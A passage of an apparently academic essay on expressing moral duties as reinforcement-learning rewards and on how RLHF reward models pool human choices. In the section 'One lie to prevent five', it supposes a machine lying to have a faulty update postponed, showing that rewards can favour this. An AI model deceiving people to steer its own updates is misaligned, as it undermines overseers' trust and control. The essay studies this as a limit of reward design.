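This doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true, because we can't prove mathematically that everything people mean by a goal meets the five conditions. Someone who thinks happiness and justice are incomparable will say that some goals don't meet the first. Psychologists have found that people's choices often violate the conditions, but Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal differs from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, and that their theorem concerns goals that people can express rationally. That reply is fair for mistakes in gambling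 but less helpful in ethics, where people who violate a condition often do so on reflection and deny that they are being irrational.

### Discounts that vary

The discount in this theorem can vary from event to event. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) had already shown why a single fixed discount factor may not be enough. In its example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path, and can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the low path is worth 100, on the high path 50 and on the middle path 0. Pitis also assigns utilities to four plans that include jumps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards that fit the low path and these four plans imply values of −30 for the high path and −20 for the middle path, which reverses the order of those two paths. The same reversal occurs with every fixed factor below 1.

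Pitis derives a more flexible rule from seven axioms. Four concern gambles, and the other three require an agent to ignore actions that can never occur, to keep its preferences between plans consistent before and after it acts, and to give less and less weight to the distant future. The resulting discount depends on the state and the action, and can exceed 1 for some state-action pairs as long as the agent discounts in the long run. Pitis also proves that for any fixed factor below 1, there is a reward function under which the best policy ranks first and has the correct value. But that reward function may misrank worse policies, so an agent that never finds the best policy could be misled.

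Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh get almost the same formula from a single extra condition, memorylessness, meaning that what has already happened never changes which of two futures is better. Under a stronger condition, additivity, there is no discount, and the value of a history is the plain sum of its rewards.

| Result | What the preferences rank | Value of an event followed by a future |
|---|---|---|
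| Pitis | Starting states combined with policies | Reward, plus the future times a factor that may exceed 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, memorylessness | Lotteries over courses of events | Reward, plus the future times any positive factor |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, additivity | Lotteries over courses of events | Reward, plus the future |
| Bowling and colleagues | Lotteries over histories | Reward, plus the future times a factor from 0 to 1 |

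Under all of these rules, an event can make the difference between two later futures larger or smaller, but it can never reverse which one is better. Many moral judgements, such as the idea that like cases deserve like treatment, do allow an event to reverse the order.

### Two claimants

Lena and Omar apply to a housing office for the same grant, and their cases are alike in every relevant way. A program decides Lena's claim on Monday and Omar's on Tuesday. It should treat them alike, so granting both claims or refusing both should be better than granting only one. The state records only whose claim is open.

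Let the rewards on Monday be a for granting and b for refusing, and let the rewards on Tuesday, after any discount, be c for granting and d for refusing. The four possible totals are a + c, a + d, b + c and b + d.

| | Omar's claim granted | Omar's claim refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lena's claim granted | a + c | a + d |
| Lena's claim refused | b + c | b + d |

The two equal treatments have a combined total of a + b + c + d, and so do the two unequal ones. If each equal treatment scored higher than each unequal one, the equal pair would have the larger total. So no choice of rewards can produce this ranking, whatever the discount.

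A designer could give a reward of 1 for each grant, so that granting both requests earns 2, granting only one earns 1 and refusing both earns 0. That suits anyone who thinks it better to house one person than nobody, but not an office that objects above all to arbitrary differences, or a court sentencing two people for the same offence.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that there are many tasks of this kind. One of its examples reverses the housing office case by requiring the agent to choose a different action in each of two states. In another, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The paper also distinguishes two standards for expressing a set of acceptable policies through rewards. The weaker standard requires each acceptable policy to be better than every unacceptable one, and the stricter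 standard also requires the acceptable policies to be equally good. Treating Lena and Omar alike meets neither standard. "House at least one of the two" meets the weaker one, with totals of 2, 1 and 1 against 0, but not the stricter one, because rewards that made the three acceptable results equal would make refusing both just as good.

A computer can quickly check whether such rewards exist. Abel and colleagues turn the task into a set of linear inequalities, and their algorithm either finds suitable rewards or reports that there are none. They tried it on random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings, some sets had no suitable rewards, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies were less alike. They also proved that a task can have suitable rewards in each of two environments but no single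 reward function that works in both. We can't tell from the experiment how many real duties would lack suitable rewards, because real duties are not random sets of policies.

Rewards also can't capture what an agent would have done in a situation that never arises. Two assistants may always behave identically, although one would have lied if offered a bribe. They receive the same rewards, so no reward function can rank one above the other. Abel and colleagues count a case like this as a task that rewards cannot express, while Bowling and colleagues exclude it by assuming that policies with the same results are equally good. Hutcheson valued benevolence even when nothing tested it, so for him this assumption would leave out some of what makes people good. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines a related class, modal tasks, which concern what is possible as well as what happens.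 A duty to leave people able to change their minds would be an example.

### Recording the first decision

The housing office can solve its problem by recording Monday's decision in the state. Tuesday then has two possible states, "Lena's claim was granted" and "Lena's claim was refused", and the program receives 1 if it treats Omar the same way and 0 otherwise. Both equal treatments now receive more reward than either unequal one.

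This also shows that the original task violated the condition that an earlier event must not reverse the preference between later ones. Granting Lena's claim makes it better to grant Omar's, and refusing hers makes it better to refuse his. With the original states, no summed reward with a discount from 0 to 1 can represent that reversal. Once the state includes Monday's decision, granting Omar's claim after granting Lena's and granting it after refusing hers are different events with different rewards, so no preference is reversed.

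How hard it is to learn from past decisions depends on how much the state has to record. After 20 claimants there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible lists of decisions, so a program that learned about each list separately would almost never see the same one twice. If all the cases are alike, the state only has to record whether the claims so far were all granted, all refused, or mixed. But real claims come in many kinds, and treating like cases alike would require a record for each kind.

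Pitis gives a general method for keeping the record short. Two histories can share a state if they end in the same situation and lead to the same preferences among all later plans. But he notes that there may be infinitely many such states even if the original environment had only a few. We would also have to know which differences between histories matter morally before we could group them, and working that out is usually the hard part of treating like cases alike.

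### Promises and desert

The same remedy works well for promises. Suppose it is better for an assistant to help Ben than to write Ana's report, unless it has promised her the report. The promise reverses the preference, which violates memorylessness if the state doesn't record the promise. A discount for making promises would not help, because it would change the importance of both tasks by the same factor. If the state lists open promises, it needs only one entry for each, which the assistant can delete when it keeps the promise or is released from it.

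Desert is harder to express as summed reward. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross imagined two worlds with equal amounts of virtue and vice and equal amounts of pleasure and pain. In one the virtuous are happy and the vicious unhappy, and in the other it is the reverse. Ross thought the first world was better. A sum can miss this difference if each event is scored separately. Suppose a generous act earns 5, a cruel act −5 and a holiday 3. If one person is generous on Monday, another is cruel, and one of them has a holiday on Friday, the total is 3 whoever gets the holiday. For the total to be higher when the generous person gets it, Friday's reward has to depend on Monday's conduct.

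So the state must contain what people have done, sometimes years earlier, along with their excuses and any punishment they have already had. Even a complete record would not settle how long past acts should affect what someone deserves. Many countries treat minor convictions as spent after some years, so designing a machine to count them indefinitely would mean taking a side in a moral dispute.

A utilitarian can reject this line of thought by holding that a broken promise matters only because it will disappoint Ana and make her less trusting, and that punishment matters only because it deters. Everything relevant then lies in the future. Memorylessness therefore fits some moral theories better than others, unless the designer adds the past to the state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also describe a stricter condition, path-obliviousness, under which two courses with the same start and the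 same end are equally good. It suits goals like winning at chess, where it doesn't matter how the player wins. Someone who thinks that lying is wrong in itself can accept this condition only if the final state shows who has lied.

### A fair coin

Suppose a hospital has one dose of a medicine, and two patients need it equally. As in Diamond's objection to Harsanyi, tossing a coin to decide who gets the dose seems better than giving it to the first patient. But if the outcomes in which each patient gets the dose are equally good, the independence condition implies that tossing a coin is no better.

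1. Since A is as good as B, an even chance of A or B is as good as an even chance of B or B.
2. An even chance of B or B is just B, so the toss is exactly as good as giving the dose to the second patient, and also as good as giving it to the first.

Rewards have the same limitation. If treating either patient earns 10, tossing a coin to choose between them also earns 10 on average. Whatever the two rewards are, their average can't be higher than the larger one. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues recall the standard result that every Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy without randomness. So a designer can allow a program to toss a coin, but can't make this the only optimal policy by rewarding who gets the dose.

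The designer can count the toss as part of the outcome. For example, treating the winner of a fair toss could earn a reward of 12, while treating the loser, or treating anyone without a toss, could earn 10. The state then has to record the toss and its result. A flat bonus for every toss would not work, because it would just reward endless tossing.

Describing the outcomes more finely makes the hospital's preferences fit independence, but we could remove any apparent violation the same way. In *Weighing Goods*, John Broome answers that we may treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This rule lets us distinguish the outcomes here, because a patient who lost a fair toss has less to complain about than one whom the hospital passed over. But someone must then make a moral judgement about fairness before we can tell whether the hospital's preferences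 satisfy independence.

### One lie to prevent five

Suppose a machine could prevent five lies that people would tell tomorrow by telling one lie today. If every lie has a reward of −1, whoever tells it, the total is −1 if the machine lies and −5 if it doesn't, or −4.5 with a discount factor of 0.9. To maximise total reward, the machine should lie. Many people who believe in a duty not to lie would disagree, because they think the duty is to avoid lying themselves, not to minimise lying. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick called such duties side constraints. They limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing violations of those same constraints.

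Philosophers such as James Dreier and Douglas Portmore have tried to restate duties like this one as values to be maximised, which they call consequentialising. They count the act itself as part of its outcome and rank outcomes from the agent's own point of view, so one lie by this machine can rank as worse for it than five lies by others. The reward function then subtracts 1 for each lie the machine tells and nothing for anyone else's. The machine gets 0 if it is honest and −1 if it lies, so it stays honest.

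This doesn't cover a machine that could prevent its own later lies. Suppose a faulty update will make it tell five lies tomorrow unless it lies today to have the update postponed. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is again 1 for lying today and 4.5 for staying honest, so the rewards favor lying. A factor below 0.2 would keep the machine honest, but would also make it give little weight to every other future good, and 50 later lies would require a factor below 0.02. A large enough benefit would also outweigh any finite penalty. An absolute ban would require either a lexical priority, which violates continuity, or removing lying from the available actions, in which case the rewards would no longer express the duty.

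One could instead limit the expected number of lies and maximise some other reward within that limit. Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this form can violate independence. Suppose a careless way of answering clients helps 10 of them and misleads 0.2 on average, while a careful way helps 5 and misleads none. With a limit of 0.1, the careful way is better because the careless way exceeds the limit. Now suppose there is an even chance that no clients come. The careless way is then expected to help 5 and mislead 0.1, which is within the limit. It is now the better choice, because the careful way is expected to help only 2.5. Few people who object to misleading clients would accept the careless way just because the clients might not turn up, so the fault here seems to lie with the limit rather than with independence.

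Critics of consequentialising have several objections.

- It is too easy. If we already know which acts a theory permits, we can always put those acts at the top of a ranking, but the ranking then explains nothing. The reward of 1 for doing the right thing and −1 for anything else has the same fault.
- Mark Schroeder argued in 2007 that "good relative to an agent" is not the ordinary notion of good. Maximising seemed attractive because it is hard to see how it could be wrong to do what is best. That thought loses much of its force if "best" means only best relative to one agent.
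- Campbell Brown argued in 2011 that some theories can't be restated in this way. If a theory says that a person can face a choice in which every option is wrong, no ranking will reproduce it, because some option always comes out at least as good as the rest.

Portmore replies to the first objection that the ranking can reflect what the agent has most reason to want, which would make it more than a list of verdicts. The objection matters less to a designer, who needs rewards that produce the right behaviour and can look elsewhere for an explanation of why it is right. But the designer needs to know the verdicts before setting the rewards. When every option is wrong, the rewards can all be negative, but a machine that maximises them will still rank one option as the best thing to do.

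### Duty, goodness and fitting response

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) approach the question of what rewards stand for through the philosophical study of how concepts like "right", "good" and "reason" are related. They first treat a machine's own interests as a set of rewards, then apply the same scheme to morality.

Goodness comes in degrees and can be neutral, so it fits a reward, which can be positive, negative or zero. Because "right" and "wrong" don't come in degrees, Knoks and Slavkovik call an action right if it belongs to the best policy. An apology with a reward of -2 that saves a friendship with a later reward of 10 is then bad in itself but right as part of the best policy. A response is fitting if it "gets things right", as when someone gives money to a medical charity because people are dying. In their account, an action is fitting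 because it belongs to the best policy.

The last of these links is the least convincing. In Knoks and Slavkovik's own example, someone who donates because most doctors have brown eyes does not get things right, even though the donation is the same as one made for a good reason. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state but not why, so it can't distinguish the two donors. The scheme also depends entirely on the rewards it starts from. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an earlier model in which a machine does not know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them, but can ask first. If the answer is baking, baking earns 1, and if the answer is killing, killing earns 3. On their analysis, killing is morally right whenever the answer is killing.

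They prefer several reward functions to one, mainly because a single number allows only one kind of moral reason. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner should break the promise to save a drowning child, but the promise still counts, which is why an apology is due. Suppose saving the child adds 100 and breaking the promise subtracts 5. The total of 95 doesn't show the reason for apologising, but two separate functions would.

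Separate functions also help to distinguish morality from a machine's other goals. In one experiment that Knoks and Slavkovik criticise, researchers trained a program to play the video game Pac-Man well without eating ghosts. The program learned a single set of rewards from demonstrations of the desired behaviour, and these combined a strong penalty for eating ghosts with ordinary rewards for playing well. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that nothing in this system justifies calling the program's behaviour moral. They prefer work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which gives each value its own reward function and ranks the values in a fixed order, but they object that the order never changes. For example, a child's welfare outweighs a promise if the child is drowning, but perhaps not if the child has only grazed a knee.

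A single reward function could handle both the drowning child and the grazed knee, because it can weight a child's welfare differently in each state. The case for several functions is therefore stronger when the aim is to explain a machine's decisions than when it is to extend what the machine can be made to do. Separate functions would also not be enough to make the machine apologise to the friend the next day for missing the dinner. The state would still have to record that the machine broke a promise.

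## What rewards learned from human choices measure

Developers can't write down a reward for every answer a chatbot might give, so they can fit a reward model to choices between pairs of answers. Bai and colleagues used a language model's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make the choices, and they say only which answer they prefer. But the reward model returns numbers, and the sizes of the differences between them affect the training.

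### From choices to numbers

Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the rewards of answers A and B, the probability that a person chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The formula gives a 50% probability of choosing A when the two rewards are equal, 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Fitting finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If 75 out of 100 people choose A, the best-fitting difference in reward is log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10.

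| Share choosing A | Fitted difference in reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 100% | No finite value |

In the last row, a larger difference always fits better, so researchers often add a small penalty for large rewards.

The unit of reward therefore comes from people's mistakes and disagreements. Two answers differ by 1 in reward if people choose the better one 73% of the time. Suppose careful annotators pick the more accurate of two medical answers 95% of the time, and tired ones 75%. The fitted differences are 2.94 and 1.10, although the answers, and the good each would do a patient, are the same in both cases. If tiredness shrank every difference by the same factor, it would only change the unit. But people make more mistakes about some subjects than others, so a subject that is hard to judge will seem to matter less.

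The ratios between differences also depend on the assumed distribution of errors. If errors follow a bell curve, as in an older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, a 99% majority implies a difference about 3.4 times as large as a 75% majority does. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it is 4.2 times as large. The two assumptions are hard to distinguish with data because their predictions can be close. If 75% choose A over B and 75% choose B over C, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 90% will choose A over C, and the bell curve predicts 91%. Neither model allows cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, though *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that human preferences contain them.

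*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous medical advice. If the majority is 99% in both cases, the formula gives both improvements a value of 4.60. Edgeworth made a similar assumption when he counted all just noticeable increases in pleasure as equal.

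Ranking the possible answers to a request is enough to find the best one, but training changes a chatbot's answers to many requests at once, and some get worse as others improve. The size of the differences in reward helps determine which ones get worse. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test comparisons through a training run, the chatbot fit people's choices worse at the end than at the start on 27% of them.

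### Pooling people who disagree

Suppose that 60% of people slightly prefer A, 40% strongly prefer B, and nobody makes mistakes when choosing. A then gets 60% of the choices, and the reward model scores it 0.41 higher than B. If A's supporters each gain 0.1 from getting A, and B's supporters each gain 0.9 from getting B, the average gain per person is 0.06 from A and 0.36 from B, so B is better. If we swap the two gains, the averages are 0.54 from A and 0.04 from B, so A is better. People would make the same choices in both cases, so we can't tell the two cases apart from this data, however much of it we collect.

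Mistakes reveal a little about the strength of preferences, because people with slight preferences make more of them. But once people are nearly certain to choose one answer, a stronger preference hardly changes their choices. Aouad and colleagues describe a population in which 70% like an option by 1 unit and 30% dislike it by M units. Under the formula, 53% of choices favour the option if M is 3, and 51% do if M is 100. The option's average utility is −0.2 in the first case and −29.3 in the second, but the reward model gives it the higher reward in both.

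Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analysed the general effects of pooled fitting. They call anything that affects people's choices but does not reach the reward model "hidden context". In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for poor students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, so most students have a few lines less to read, but a poor student may miss the chance to go to college.

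They prove that if people compare all pairs equally often, the learned rewards rank the answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average share of choices against the other answers. This is because, ignoring the small penalty, the fit is best when each answer's predicted average share matches its actual one, and a higher reward means a higher predicted share.

Suppose A is a direct answer, B is a cautious one, and C is a clumsier version of B. Sixty percent of people rank them A, B, C, and the rest rank them B, C, A.

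| Answer | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although most people prefer A to both of the others. A may also have the highest average utility, for instance if the majority value A, B and C at 1, 0.1 and 0, and the minority value them at 0, 0.3 and 0.2. Yet if the developer leaves out C, which is nobody's first choice, A gets a higher reward than B. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on whether C is included, which violates Arrow's condition on pairs. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, also follows the Borda count.

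Pooled fitting ranks answers by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because opinions about the grant vary much more than opinions about, say, essay tips. Siththaranjan and colleagues see a possible advantage in giving less weight to extreme preferences, since letting the people with the most extreme ones decide could be dangerous. That worry is reasonable, but the Borda count gives less weight to the poor student's strong preference as well as the fanatic's.

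The same thing happens when developers pool choices that answer different questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested the models on prompts written to trick chatbots into harmful answers. The model trained only on the helpfulness choices preferred the harmful answer for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained only on the harmlessness choices and 25% for the model trained on both.

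Their remedy is to learn a range of possible rewards for each answer, so that a wide range indicates disagreement. When they scored each answer near the bottom of its range, the rate fell to 13%, and accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Scoring this way suits a developer who wants to avoid harm, but it penalises any answer that people disagree about, such as information about the Pell Grant, which some students would value far more than others.

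### How much average utility can go missing

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how large the loss can be. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with their utility differences multiplied by a number β. A larger β means that people more reliably choose the option they prefer. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data.

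They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

If people choose the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34. So in the worst case, the best method achieves about 43% of the highest possible average.

To see why, suppose that 19% of people give one special answer a utility of 1 and all others 0, while the remaining 81% give the special answer 0 and all others 0.1. The minority almost always choose the special answer, and the majority often choose it by mistake. When β is 4.6, these effects balance and every comparison comes out at about 50–50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.19 and the others 0.08, but nothing in the data shows which answer is special, so if there are many answers, a guess will almost always be wrong.

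Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in direct comparisons, so its guarantee holds whichever answer is really best. For ordinary RLHF, Gölz and colleagues prove only that distortion is at most the square of the limit, about 5.5, even when the chatbot is free to give any answer. Developers usually also keep a chatbot close to its original behaviour, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. This can happen because the reward model fits common comparisons at the expense of rare ones. It may therefore misjudge two answers that people seldom compared, and staying close to the original behaviour may leave the chatbot little choice except between those two. Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when the compared answers come from the original chatbot, which is closer to common practice.

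These are worst cases, and real disagreements may be milder. But the result also assumes a common scale for utility. Everyone has the same β, so the difference in utility at which Ann chooses correctly 73% of the time is treated as equal to the difference at which Ben does. If Ben clicks carelessly, his choices look like those of someone who hardly cares about the outcome. The method therefore uses noise in people's choices to compare their utilities, and anyone who doubts that equally noticeable pleasures are equally large has the same reason to doubt this comparison.

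### Asking again, and counting majorities

We could learn more about the strength of a preference by asking the same person the same question several times. Someone who chooses A nine times out of ten presumably prefers it more strongly than someone who chooses it six times. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) calculate how many repetitions it takes to rank chatbots by average utility. If the smallest gap between two chatbots is Δ, averaging the estimates for each person can take on the order of 1/Δ² repetitions. The best possible methods need only on the order of log(1/Δ). For a gap of 0.01, ignoring constants, that is about 5 repetitions instead of 10,000.

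Existing data fall far short of this. Aiyer and Shao report that an early dataset from LM Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Their calculation also assumes that each repetition is an independent draw. But a person who remembers choosing A will probably choose it again, so ten identical answers may only show that the person remembers the first.

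Aouad and colleagues propose a sign estimator that needs neither repetitions nor users' identities. They first show why ordinary fitting discounts strong preferences. Under simplifying assumptions, ordinary fitting weights each person by the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that they choose the first of two answers. This is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and about 0.01 for someone who is 99% likely to choose one of the answers. The sign estimator scores a model on whether it puts each pair in the order people chose, not on how well it predicts the size of the majority.

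The sign estimator gives the right order if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In that case, for everyone who likes an answer more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less by the same amount, so the majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility. But the population in which 70% like an option a little and 30% hate it is not symmetric. The sign estimator makes the same mistake there as ordinary fitting, because 51% of the choices still favour the option.

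Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, made by giving a language model real people's survey answers. Across 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers, the estimator's results differed from the average preference on about 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for ordinary fitting. This shows that the estimator can work without perfect symmetry. However, the researchers calculated the "true" utilities from the simulated people's choice probabilities using the same logistic formula, so the test could not show whether those utilities measure how much anything matters to anyone.

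A model could also give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns from one comparison per person and achieves Gölz and colleagues' optimal bound for every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. When one comparison per person was simulated from people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 on average, against 1.28 for Nash learning. If a chatbot knew that a student was poor, it could mention the Pell Grant to that student and leave it out of its answers to others. But the council can carry out only one plan for its land, so Ann and Ben can't each have their own.

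### Asking how much people would pay

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best chatbot if annotators record only which of two answers is better, so they want developers to collect a different kind of data.

1. Suppose two chatbots differ on two requests. The first gives the better medical answer, and the second gives the better-written poem.
2. One possible developer cares more about the medical answer and prefers the first chatbot. Another cares more about the poem and prefers the second.
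3. Both developers agree about which medical answer is better and which poem is better, so they would produce the same data.
4. A method that sees only the data must choose the same chatbot for both, so it fails one of them.

The Bradley-Terry formula estimates strengths from how often people choose each answer. But a typical dataset has only one choice for each pair, and even with more choices, the frequencies can mislead, as the spelling mistake shows.

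Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five annotators how much they would pay to have the better answer instead of the worse one. They collected over 25,000 such amounts, and the annotators reported that this took 6–10% longer than just choosing the better answer. They then adapted DPO to fit the amounts. After rescaling, one annotator valued getting a real explanation of data structures instead of an error message at 6.34, but getting a slightly more formal definition of "nuclear family" at only 0.13.

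In the most direct test, annotators judged two chatbots that differed on only three requests, so they could also say which chatbot they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the preferred chatbot in 90% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on amounts favoured the preferred chatbot in 92% and DPO in 33%. This is good evidence that the amounts carry information about trade-offs, though some annotators may have compared the chatbots by adding up the amounts they had just named.

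The gains were smaller when Whitfill and Slocum trained a language model on the full dataset. The two methods favoured people's preferred answers about equally often, in 51.6% and 51.1% of new cases. When the researchers weighted each case by the amount people would pay, training on amounts scored 56.7% and the other method 52.8%. Training on amounts did worse where the answers differed mainly in style, as one would expect from a method that gives style less weight.

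Adding up what different people would pay raises the council's problem again, because a pound is worth more to Ben than to Ann, who earns ten times as much. If Ann would pay £10 for a funnier limerick and Ben £2 for the correct dose of a medicine, the limerick counts five times as much as the dose. Whitfill and Slocum's proof assumes that a pound is always worth the same, which is harmless for small sums within one person's budget but not for comparing people with such different incomes.

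Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation, which removes much of the effect of income. If the standard deviation is £10 for Ann and £1 for Ben, the limerick scores 1 and the dose 2. But this is the equal-variance rule again. If Ben asks the chatbot mostly about medicines and Ann asks mostly for limericks, its answers matter more to Ben, and the division removes that difference along with the difference in income. They justify the division by a theorem that multiplying all of one person's rewards by a constant changes nothing, but the theorem does not cover multiplying each person's rewards by a different constant before combining them.

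One possible reply is that the data are evidence about what one developer wants, with the annotators as helpers, so the rewards don't combine different people's good. Income is then a smaller problem, but the rewards no longer measure what is good for users.

### Votes, limits on harm and the worst-off

Developers could also change the objective. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes each person's preferences as a list of weights on features of the possible decisions. A second list, the model's "impact", records how far its decisions favour each feature. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the person's gain compared with deciding by coin toss. The impacts a model can have form a convex set, so any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable. A developer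 can therefore look for the largest total gain within whatever limits on harm it chooses.

Suppose a program decides whether kidneys go first to younger patients or to those who have waited longest. Putting younger patients first would make Priya 8 units better off and Quentin and Rosa each 1 unit worse off.

| Rule | How often younger patients come first | Priya's gain over a coin toss | Quentin's and Rosa's gain, each |
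|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | Always | 4 | −0.5 |
| Largest sum, nobody loses more than 0.25 | 75% of the time | 2 | −0.25 |
| Best for whoever gains least | 50% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Follow a person chosen at random | A third of the time | −1.33 | 0.17 |
| Majority vote | Never | −4 | 0.5 |

If the program maximises the sum of reported gains, Quentin can get his way by claiming that he would lose 10 units. Under the last two rules, exaggerating doesn't help him, because the program uses only the direction of his preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that both rules are strategyproof, meaning that nobody can get a better result by misreporting, and that both choose what everyone wants when everyone agrees. But both rules give Priya's 8 units no more weight than Rosa's 1.

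The first three rules use the sizes of people's gains, so they depend on how those sizes were made comparable. "Worst-off" also has a different meaning here than it usually has for Rawls and other philosophers who give priority to the worst-off, because gains are measured against a coin toss and not by how well people's lives are going. A healthy millionaire who gains nothing from the program counts as worse off than a dying patient who gains a little.

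### Preferences or agreed standards

Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong basis for training. A choice between two answers does not record the reason for it, so the reward model gets the same data whether someone preferred an answer because it was true, kind or flattering. They also deny that rational people must have preferences that fit a single utility function, and point out that expected utility theory does not tell us which preferences are acceptable. They want everyone affected to negotiate standards suited to a system's social role, such as that of an assistant, and developers to train the system to meet them. A tutor, for example, should correct a student's mistakes even if the student prefers praise.

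One reply is that annotators can judge answers by a standard instead of their own tastes, for example by choosing the answer a good tutor would give. This is sensible, but it accepts the main objection, since the standard would then explain why one answer should get the higher reward. A more serious difficulty is that people also disagree about standards. Parents and teachers may rank honesty and encouragement differently, and combining their rankings brings back Arrow's problem. Negotiation helps somewhat, because both sides can accept a compromise without measuring how much either gives up. If they can't agree, someone still has to decide whose view counts for more.

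Developers have published only some of the information needed to judge how they handle this. In 2022, OpenAI reported that about 40 contractors judged answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In its system card for the Claude 4 models (2025), Anthropic says that it uses data-work platforms to find people who choose between answers, but it gives neither their number nor a rule for combining their choices when they disagree. Also in 2025, OpenAI asked more than a thousand people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its published rules. It changed some of the rules as a result, but it decided itself which changes to make.
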